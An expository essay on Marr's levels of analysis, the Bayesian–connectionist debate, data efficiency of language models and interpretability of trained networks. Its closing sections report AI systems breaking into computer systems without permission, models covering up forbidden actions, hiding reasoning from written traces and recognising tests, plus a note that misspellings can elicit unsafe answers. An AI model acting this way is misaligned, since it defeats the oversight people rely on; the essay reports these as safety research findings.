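On the model's analysis of the task, a learner who receives random examples of an unknown set should weigh every candidate set by its prior and its size. This explains why people's guesses are sensible, and it also predicts that people should generalise more cautiously only when the examples come from the set itself. If somebody picks four numbers without knowing the program and it happens to accept them all, the examples are no likelier under a small set than under a large one, so "even numbers" should remain as credible as "powers of two". Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2010) report in *Probabilistic models of cognition* that preschool children and even infants are sensitive to this difference. It is hard to see what would have suggested the experiment without an analysis of the task.

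The model does not imply that people consider all 5,083 hypotheses or calculate probabilities. A person might think of just one hypothesis at a time, drawn with a probability equal to its posterior, and answer according to it. After seeing 16, such a person would accept 17 about a third of the time. People's answers often do vary in this way, and Vul and colleagues argued in 2014 that answering like this can be a sensible use of limited mental resources. Less is understood about how neurons could implement the model. Griffiths and his co-authors admitted that little was known about how a brain could represent rules or grammars at all, and considered this the biggest challenge for theoretical neuroscience.

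Size alone would favour the set containing only 2, 8, 16 and 64 over the powers of two, by (6/4)⁴, or about five to one. Nobody guesses "powers of two except 4 and 32", and the model doesn't produce that answer because Tenenbaum left such sets out. He chose which kinds of hypothesis to include based on an earlier analysis of which digits people consider similar. Marr had derived his rules for stereo vision from facts about surfaces, whereas Tenenbaum's theory comes partly from the task and partly from people's existing ideas about numbers. The theory doesn't explain where those ideas come from.

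### The exchange of 2010

*Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published two opposing articles about that gap in 2010. Griffiths, Tenenbaum and their co-authors argued for starting at the computational level. They compared the two approaches to building a bridge from opposite ends, and expected faster progress from their own end.

Griffiths and colleagues' best evidence was a comparison of structures. In one experiment, people learned that horses, cows and dolphins had some property, and judged whether all mammals were likely to have it. A Bayesian model can be built on the assumption that animals close together on a family tree tend to share properties, or that animals close together in a two-dimensional space do. The tree fitted people's answers better. In another experiment, people judged whether a type of Native American artefact found near Houston, Durham and Orlando was likely to be found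 near all major American cities, and the two-dimensional space was the better fit. Griffiths and colleagues argued that a connectionist commits to one kind of representation, patterns over hidden units, before asking which structure suits the problem. They added that a network may solve a problem without anyone knowing why it succeeds, and that small changes in how its units work could alter what emerges from it.

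McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues (2010) opened the connectionist case in *Letting structure emerge* with an anthill, which can have tunnels deep underground and rise 7.5 metres into the air. The ants have no blueprint. They sense gases building up in the nest and carry grains of dirt outside, and the passages are a by-product. An accurate plan of the anthill would not explain how the ants made it. Trees, rules and grammars might be plans in this sense, and a theory that gives the learner a list of possible plans assumes much of what it ought to explain. Rogers and McClelland later made a related point about innate knowledge. Reading and counting both follow rules fairly closely, yet evolution cannot have prepared people for alphabets, some cultures have no counting system, and no child is born with a hypothesis such as "powers of two".

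McClelland and colleagues also argued that someone who starts with the task may describe the wrong task, much as Marr had accused people who started with mechanisms of computing the wrong function. Infants of eight to ten months who have repeatedly found a toy at one place will reach there again even after watching an experimenter hide it at another. Jean Piaget took this to mean that they don't yet understand that objects exist independently of their own actions. Bayesian modellers could easily restate this as a missing hypothesis, although they had not particularly studied the error. But infants sometimes make the same mistake when there is no toy at all, and stop making it if someone changes their posture between reaches. A model of how the brain plans a reach, in which traces of earlier movements compete with the latest event, predicted both results. An ideal solution to the problem of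 tracking hidden objects would therefore have been irrelevant to the error.

Griffiths and colleagues had a good answer to the complaint about built-in hypotheses, which is that every learner has them, including networks. A network's hypotheses are all the functions that its weights could produce. Training it to reduce its errors while keeping its weights small is equivalent to searching for the most probable of these functions under a particular prior. The difference is that Bayesian modellers have to write their assumptions down. They can also let a model learn its priors. For example, a child who notices that balls are alike in shape, and that cups are too, can infer that the next new word probably names things of the same shape, and so learn it from one example. This doesn't fully explain where priors come from, since something must first make shape a candidate. Connectionists have the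 same difficulty with the choice of input units.

The two sides of the exchange offered rival theories at Marr's top level, the computational level. McClelland and colleagues wrote that the entities in Bayesian models are "occasionally useful but often misleading", which Griffiths and colleagues read as opposition to high-level explanation in general. But McClelland and colleagues said that they gave function, algorithm and implementation equal weight, and they had their own account of the function. In their account, a learner has to predict what will happen or what properties a thing will have in a given context, but does not have to identify the correct structure. They also thought that knowing what a mechanism does easily gives clues to what it is for, so mechanism and function should be studied together.

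### How children sort living things

Both sides had modelled how people come to organise animals and plants. In the Bayesian model, by Charles Kemp and Tenenbaum, the learner compares several types of structure, such as a tree, a ring, a set of clusters or a space, and finds the one that best accounts for the properties of the species. For living things, the best structure is a tree. The model's main prediction was that people would extend a new property more readily from one animal to another if the two were close together on the tree, and adults' judgements supported it.

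Timothy Rogers and McClelland trained a network that David Rumelhart and Peter Todd had devised. Given a thing and a context, such as "canary" and "can", the network learns to turn on the units for "move", "grow", "fly" and "sing". Nobody gives it any categories. As its weights change, its hidden units first come to respond differently to plants and animals, and only later to different kinds of animals. Children's knowledge seems to develop in much the same order.

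The network also predicts a particular mistake. Suppose that eight of every ten animals in its training are dogs and one is a goat, and that it still produces the same hidden pattern for all animals. Its squared error is then lowest when it outputs 0.8 for the name "dog" and 0.1 for "goat", so its strongest output for a goat is "dog". Once the hidden patterns separate, the strongest output is the correct name. Children also make errors of this sort, and McClelland and colleagues complained that models stated only at the top level had not addressed most of these findings.

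The complaint is justified, but the findings may not settle the matter. A Bayesian learner that prefers simple structures would presumably also start with a few broad categories, and would have the same reason to guess the most common name for anything in the category "animal". The network shows that nobody has to supply the categories in advance.

The models conflict more directly over resemblances that cut across a tree. Predatory birds, fish and mammals share features that their prey lack, and a single tree cannot represent this. The network can learn such partial resemblances, and it can group the same things differently in different contexts. In the context "can", for example, it treats all plants as alike, because all they can do is grow. Griffiths and colleagues could add further structures to their model, but the modeller would have to think of each one.

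They also disagree about what happens when an adult tells a child that dolphins look like fish but are really mammals. Griffiths and colleagues expected that this sentence could drastically change what the child infers about dolphins, because a learner with an explicit tree can move dolphins to another branch, which they thought a network could not easily do. McClelland and colleagues replied that people can memorise such a fact at once, but that deeper reorganisation takes years, during which the old beliefs survive alongside the new one. A good test would be to tell children the fact and then ask them, on the same day and again months later, whether dolphins have lungs or lay eggs. Neither article cites an experiment of this kind, and each side treated its expectation as obvious.

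### What Jones and Love objected to

A year later, Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, criticised Bayesian modelling for reasons that did not depend on preferring networks. They wrote that Bayes' rule itself is conceptually trivial. The substance of a model lies in its hypotheses and in the shortcuts used to calculate its predictions, and modellers seldom made clear which of these were claims about the mind. Few had measured the environment to which people were supposedly adapted, and few compared several Bayesian models of the same task. Jones and Love saw parallels with behaviourism and evolutionary psychology, which had also set mechanisms aside or relied on assumptions about what is optimal.

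The number game shows how much freedom a modeller can have in choosing priors. With equal priors, the three hypotheses in the table predict that people who have seen 16 will give 17 a rating of 0.33. If the real ratings had averaged 0.49, a modeller could have matched them by giving "numbers from 10 to 20" twice the prior probability of each of the others. McClelland and colleagues had made the stronger claim in 2010 that any behaviour would be consistent with some rational analysis.

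The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes three main replies from Bayesian modellers. One is to measure the prior. In 2006 Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people to predict everyday quantities, such as how much a film would earn or how long a cake would take to bake, and compared the predictions with the actual distributions. Another is to test the prior in a new experiment. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater had explained a common error in a logic puzzle by assuming that people expect any given description to be true of few things, and then ran experiments to test that assumption. The third is to use models that learn their priors from data.

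The first two replies work only for models whose priors have been measured independently, because those priors can't be adjusted to fit the data. Many models have priors that nobody has checked. Tenenbaum's number game falls in between. He fitted two settings to the data and took his hypotheses partly from people's own judgements, but he also compared his model with two simpler ones and showed which of its assumptions the fit depended on. The comparison of trees with spaces also shows which assumptions matter to the fit.

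Jones and Love wanted psychologists to keep using Bayesian models but to develop them together with theories of the representations and procedures that carry out the inference. Modellers had already begun to borrow approximate methods from statistics as theories of mental processes, and researchers studying resource rationality later asked how a mind should use such methods when time and memory are limited.

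### Training a network to approximate Bayes

Networks offer another way to supply the procedure, and the number game can show how. Suppose a modeller generates a very large number of games. In each, a computer picks one of the three hypotheses at random, shows the network one number from that set, and asks whether the set also includes some other number. Out of 1,650 games with each hypothesis, the network will on average see the number 16 this often:

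| Hypothesis behind the game | Games that show 16 | Is 17 in the set? | Is 32 in the set? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Powers of two | 275 | No | Yes |
| Numbers from 10 to 20 | 150 | Yes | No |
| Even numbers | 33 | No | Yes |

The number 17 belongs to the set in 150 of these 458 games, and 32 belongs to it in 308. The outputs that minimise the squared error are therefore 150/458, or 0.33, and 308/458, or 0.67, the same answers that Bayes' rule gave. If back-propagation reduces the error far enough, the network will produce these outputs, although no step of the training applies Bayes' rule and no unit has to represent a hypothesis. Training takes a long time, but each new answer then takes only a single forward pass.

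A related method, meta-learning, trains a network on many small learning problems so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. In the version closest to Bayesian modelling, the problems are sampled from a prior, and the network's starting weights come to encode that prior. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) report that networks trained this way have learned artificial languages with strict formal rules from a few examples. Until recently, only models with explicit symbols had matched people's ability to generalise from so little. In experiments where people work out rules and combine them, meta-trained networks have also matched the variety in people's answers better than purely symbolic models, because people take shortcuts that depart from the ideal.

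Griffiths and his colleagues wrote in 2010 that it was an open question whether the brain carries out Bayesian inference in a way that resembles a conventional connectionist network. The 2025 article, whose authors include researchers from both traditions, comes much closer to answering yes. It assigns symbolic systems to Marr's computational level, where they describe the problems that minds have to solve, and networks to the algorithmic level, where they explain increasingly completely how minds approximate the solutions.

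Meta-learning from a prior follows Marr's order, since someone has to state the theory of the task before generating the training problems. The modeller then still has to explain how the trained network works. The network in the example might represent something like three hypotheses in its hidden units, or it might have learned a separate answer for each pair of numbers. Its outputs for 17 and 32 would be the same in both cases. With a few thousand hypotheses and several examples at a time, memorising every case would be impractical, but many other procedures would remain possible. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues therefore call for experiments that intervene on such networks' internal representations to find out how they encode symbolic information.

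The question McClelland's side raised in 2010, where the prior comes from, also remains open. A network that expects powers of two learned to do so because a modeller put them in its training data. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues propose training networks on input more like a child's, which would show how much of the prior can come from ordinary experience.

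## What large trained networks add to the argument

Large language models are the most ambitious use so far of the network-first method. Their developers choose an architecture, a huge collection of text and an error measure, then train the network to predict the next word or piece of a word. They don't first work out what function a translator or a programmer computes, and Marr expected machines built this way to compute the wrong function.

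The method has succeeded as engineering. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly getting better at the skills that AI research requires, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. AI systems have also broken into real computer systems without permission. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, counts such cyber exploits among the unwanted behaviour that his team at the AI company Anthropic now has to explain. Although these exploits are failures of control, only a capable system could have carried them out.

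So training first is a good way to make capable systems, but capability alone can't settle whether it is also a good way to understand minds. Capability can only refute arguments that the mind is not a network because people can do something networks can't. Such an argument fails once a network learns to do the thing, but people may still do it in a different way, just as they multiply differently from a calculator.

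### Worden's five costs

Worden calls the progress "spectacular" but lists five drawbacks: very large models, very long training, little understanding of how the models work, unreliable performance, and people's readiness to see a mind in them.

Griffiths and colleagues wrote in 2025 that modern networks can have millions, billions or trillions of weights. Their size doesn't make them unlike brains. If all neurons had as many synapses as Rumelhart and McClelland gave for cortical neurons, the brain would have at least 10 trillion connections, and perhaps a thousand times as many.

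Models also still make mistakes, although Worden's main source on this is a 2023 survey, which is old in this field. The kind of mistake matters more than the number when deciding whether a network resembles a mind. Griffiths and colleagues report that people and language models both let knowledge of the world interfere with logic. For example, many people accept the invalid argument "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" because its conclusion is true. However, a misspelling or some capital letters can lead a model to give an unsafe answer to a dangerous request, which is a much less human way to fail.

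People readily see minds in things. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called it the "intentional stance" when we predict what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Worden thinks this leads people to wrongly attribute thoughts and feelings to AI systems. That risk is real, and it matters for how researchers test models, though not for whether brains work like networks. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that tests designed for people tend to reveal what models share with people and miss weaknesses that only models have. The same worry applies when models are scored on how well they predict human choices or brain activity.

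That leaves long training and poor understanding, which are the more serious costs.

### How many words does it take?

Worden considers slow learning the most important reason trained networks are not models of animal brains. He measures it partly in epochs, but an epoch is one pass through the training examples, so a network can train for many epochs on few examples. The comparison with animals depends mainly on how many different examples a learner needs.

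Researchers have estimated how many words children hear. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) puts a child's input at 100,000 to a million words a month, and at 30 to 40 million at most by the age of three. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) collects estimates for the age of five ranging from 6 million to 60 million. Language models routinely train on trillions of words. At a million words a month, a child would need about 83,000 years to hear one trillion.

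Researchers have trained networks on about as many words as a child might hear. One test is whether the networks learn to form questions. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, English speakers move the "is" of the main clause and say "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" A learner relying on word order might move the first "is" and say "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children very rarely make this mistake. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) describes networks trained on 8.5 million words of speech to children, which is near the lower end of what American children hear by age three. The networks' output fit the word-order rule better than the main-clause rule.

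Other small networks have done much better on other tests. The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, is a competition to train the best language model on limited text. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026) describes its two main tracks, which allow 10 million and 100 million words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) covers more than 30 entries and reports that the winners, which used an architecture called LTG-BERT, outperformed models trained on trillions of words. So how much data a network needs depends a good deal on its design. Many entrants also tried ordering the training text, such as by putting easy examples first, but this mostly didn't help.

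The BabyLM result covers only the challenge's own tests of grammar, language tasks and generalisation. Griffiths and colleagues still find the language abilities of models trained on child-sized data less impressive than those of large models. Limiting the amount of text also doesn't by itself limit how many times a network trains on it, whereas a child hears most sentences once.

*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* compares how vocabulary grows with the amount of language heard or read, using parents' reports of which words their children say. Children's word learning seems to speed up as they hear more language, while that of language models does not, even when the models train on speech to children. One possible explanation is that children get better at using what they hear. If so, children and models differ in more than the amount of language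 they receive, and a theory of children's learning would have to explain what improves.

A child also sees and touches things, as defenders of networks can point out, but according to Griffiths and colleagues, networks trained on video filmed from a person's own viewpoint don't yet have strong symbolic abilities either. A better reply is that evolution gives a baby's brain structure, while a network starts from random weights. On this view, the trillions of words in its training data stand in for evolution as well as childhood, and a child's quick learning is more like a trained model's ability to pick up a new task from a few examples. But evolution can't have taught anyone English, and models learn a lot of English from those words.

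Worden's objection therefore holds against large language models as accounts of how children learn, but it is weaker against networks in general. Small networks also allow an experiment that nobody could run on a child. Many linguists argue that children hear too little evidence to learn certain rules without inborn guidance, which they call the poverty of the stimulus. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* provides training texts of 10 to 100 million words to test this claim. It also includes two matched versions of the speech to children, which separate the effect of direct examples of a rule from that of the amount of text. If a network formed the question about the dog correctly without being trained on one like it, direct examples would not be necessary for every learner.

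### Predicting errors from the training task

Researchers now also apply Marr's levels to trained networks. McCoy and colleagues cite Marr and John Anderson for the idea that one can understand a system through the problem it developed to solve. Their biological example is Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds a year and has to find them months later. It does better on spatial memory tests than the scrub jay, a related bird that depends much less on stored seeds. For a language model, the problem is to predict the next word of internet text using a neural network.

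From this they predicted that a model would do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant. For example, decoding a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet is purely mechanical. But suppose a model decodes imperfectly and, judging by the letters alone, the correct but unusual sentence is 4 times as likely as a familiar one. If the familiar sentence is 100 times as common in ordinary text, Bayes' rule gives odds of 100 to 4 in its favour. A model that follows these odds will give the wrong sentence about 96% of the time.

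McCoy and colleagues tested two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on eleven tasks. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

| Task | Likely case | Accuracy | Unlikely case | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decode a simple cipher | The answer is likely text | 51% | The answer is unlikely text | 13% |
| Reverse the order of some words | The answer is a likely sentence | 97% | The answer is unlikely text | 53% |
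| Encode a sentence in a cipher | The input is a likely sentence | 21% | The input is unlikely text | 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | The most common variant | 42% | A rare variant | 23% |

In shift ciphers, a shift of 13 letters is over 100 times as common on the internet as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the answer wrong when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

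Marr's warning about wrong functions was partly right. As a decoder, GPT-4 computed the wrong function, but its errors make sense for a system trained to predict text. McCoy and colleagues worked this out from the training task without examining the model's weights. Someone who knew only that people use the model for ciphers would have had no reason to expect these errors.

These figures are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The cipher example implies that the effect should shrink as decoding improves, because no ordinary difference in frequency would matter if the letters favoured the correct sentence by a million to one. McCoy and colleagues also left out the second phase of training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, because it is much shorter. A full analysis would have to cover what that phase rewards. The approach predicts which cases will be harder, but it doesn't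 show what procedure the model follows.

### Symbols for the task, networks for the procedure

The settlement that Griffiths and colleagues proposed, with symbolic theories at Marr's computational level and networks at the algorithmic level, rests on this argument:

1. Supporters of symbolic theories relied on what people can do: combine familiar ideas, produce new sentences and learn from a few examples.
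2. Trained networks now do all three well enough that these abilities no longer separate people from networks.
3. So the abilities are no longer good evidence that people's minds work by manipulating symbols.
4. But the networks acquired them by training on the products of symbolic systems, such as language, mathematics and computer code.
5. To explain what the networks approximate, and why they behave as they do, one still has to describe those systems.

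For the second step, Griffiths and colleagues cite an analysis of GPT-2, an early language model. About 67% of the sentences it generated had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training text, and these new sentences generally obeyed the rules of English. In ordinary use, today's language models that can interpret "dogs chase cats" can also interpret "cats chase dogs", as Fodor and Pylyshyn required. Griffiths and colleagues note that a new architecture was not enough to achieve this. Scale and training in combining things also seem to have mattered.

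On this proposal, a grammar can be a correct theory of what speakers compute even if nothing in their heads uses a grammar. This division of labour is sensible, but it does not settle the old dispute about implementation. A network might approximate a grammar by its own method, or it might contain something very like a symbolic program. Griffiths and colleagues think the truth is probably somewhere in between.

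### Addition on a circle

Researchers have to look inside trained networks to find out which it is, and their clearest success so far involved a very small one. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 is 7. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no sign that 5 comes between 4 and 6.

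Training used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network quickly got the training pairs right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a late jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues then worked out the procedure from the weights and activities. To add a and b, the network does the following:

1. It treats each number as a turn around a circle. The angle for a is wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. The network represents the turn by its coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
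2. It combines the two turns with identities from school trigonometry:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. It gives each possible answer c a score by turning back through wc:
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)
   The score is 1, the highest possible, when c is the correct answer.
4. It repeats this for several values of k, adds the scores and chooses the answer with the highest total.

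*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts adding on a circle with using a slide rule, which adds lengths along a line. On a circle, a sum that passes 112 starts again from 0 without any extra step.

A clock with seven hours shows why the network uses several values of k. There, 5 + 4 is 2, and the scores for k = 1 and k = 2 are:

| Possible answer | Score for k = 1 | Score for k = 2 | Total |
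| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With k = 1 alone, the correct answer leads by 0.38. Adding k = 2 increases the lead to 1.60, because the wrong answers that score well on one circle score badly on the other. On the clock with 113 hours, any single k leaves two wrong answers with scores of about 0.998, very hard to distinguish from the correct answer's 1. The trained network mainly used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

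Nanda and colleagues showed that the network's activity resembled the formulas, and also tested whether the network relied on them. Performance fell to chance when they removed the components for those five values, but improved slightly when they removed the other 95% of the components. Replacing the network's outputs with a weighted sum of the five cosines also reduced its error on unseen pairs. Sejnowski and Rosenberg grouped NETtalk's hidden units without any such test of what the network relied on.

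They also explained the sudden jump in accuracy on new pairs. The network first memorises the training pairs, then gradually builds the circular method alongside them, and finally loses the memorised answers because training also penalises large weights. Accuracy on new pairs rises only in this last phase, when the method is already in place, so the test score alone does not show the method developing.

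This supports the third premise of the case for building first, that modellers can analyse a trained network and find out how it computes. It also illustrates the settlement that Griffiths and colleagues proposed, since arithmetic describes the task exactly and trigonometry describes the procedure. However, Nanda and colleagues knew from the start that the network was adding, so they had the complete top level before they looked for the middle one, just as Rumelhart and colleagues did with exclusive-or.

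*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows how much that kind of knowledge can matter. Networks also learn to multiply modulo a prime, but earlier analyses found a complicated mix of frequencies and suggested that this method was harder to interpret. The paper reports that the mix appeared because those analyses used a tool suited to addition. A tool suited to multiplication shows that the network converts multiplication into addition, much as logarithms do. On the seven-hour clock, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then repeat. To multiply 6 by 4, which are 3³ and 3⁴, one adds the exponents to get 3⁷. Because the powers repeat every six steps, 3⁷ is the same as 3¹, which is 3. The ordinary product, 24, also leaves 3 when divided by 7.

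The multiplication network was simple, but analysts missed this because they lacked the right mathematics of the task. This is strong support for Marr's emphasis on analyzing the task. But the mathematics of a task does not by itself identify the procedure a network uses. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) mentions earlier work in which networks trained with different settings learned qualitatively different ways of doing the same addition.

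### From a toy network to a large one

Researchers have recovered parts of procedures from large models. Griffiths and colleagues describe "induction heads", components of a transformer that copy earlier material largely regardless of its content. These can work with other components in a circuit. Given "After Ann and Tom arrived, Ann handed a book to", one component detects that Ann appears twice, another suppresses her name, and the copying component supplies "Tom". Small changes to the grammar of such sentences break the circuit, so it does not explain in general how the model handles names. Still, copying regardless of content is close to following a rule with a variable, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks would need.

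Other tools show what a model represents partway through its computation. The Jacobian lens, from Anthropic, estimates how small changes in activity at one layer affect the model's output, and uses the average to translate that activity into words. For example, if someone asks for the capital of the country that contains Kyoto, such a tool might show "Japan" at a middle layer even if the model never writes the word. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts patterns of activity into groups and mostly ignores the groups that give poor readings. This version finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. A list of such concepts is useful, but it is much less complete than the account of modular addition, which specifies every operation from input to answer.

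Two leading teams have turned away from the goal of a complete account. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, first author of the modular addition study, and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They announced that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make AI safe. A year later, Lindsey reported a similar shift at Anthropic. His team had aimed to break models down into understandable components and explain how these produce behaviour. It now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and also studies models "at different levels of abstraction".

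Worden's complaint that large models are poorly understood therefore still holds for the models as wholes, but he goes too far in saying that nobody can relate their weights to particular tasks. Researchers have done so completely for small networks and partly for large ones. The incomplete understanding of large networks creates practical problems as well as scientific ones.

### Checking a model's aims after training

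An engineer who writes a program by hand can first state what it should do, and a reviewer can compare the two. The developers of a trained model can also state what they want, but training guarantees, at best, only that the model does well on the training examples. For example, suppose a network is meant to learn exclusive-or but sees only three of the four cases: no inputs on, only the first on, and only the second on. It can get all three right by learning either exclusive-or or plain "or", which differs only in giving 1 when both inputs are on. Testing the missing case shows which function the network learned. A language model has far too many possible inputs to test them all, and some of the untested ones may involve deceiving people or escaping their control.

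Developers therefore have to look for a model's aims after training it, which Lindsey gives as a main reason for his team's new priorities. Anthropic needs to know why its models have misbehaved, including when they tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable for this purpose, because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey names Claude Mythos 5.2 as much better at this than earlier Claude models. He also reports that alignment training, which is meant to give models the right aims, "often generalizes poorly", which is a large-scale version of the exclusive-or problem.

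Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows what such checking involves. It argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the training actually used, and tests of the finished models. Its stated limitations include that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The modular addition network is a harmless example of performance changing suddenly after a long, hidden development.

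METR examined this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They relied much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and drew only on the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

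Jurkovic and colleagues had to base their reassurance largely on what the models could not yet do, because they had no full account of what the models computed, and why, to argue from instead. A month later, Kinniment and colleagues reported that capabilities were improving rapidly.
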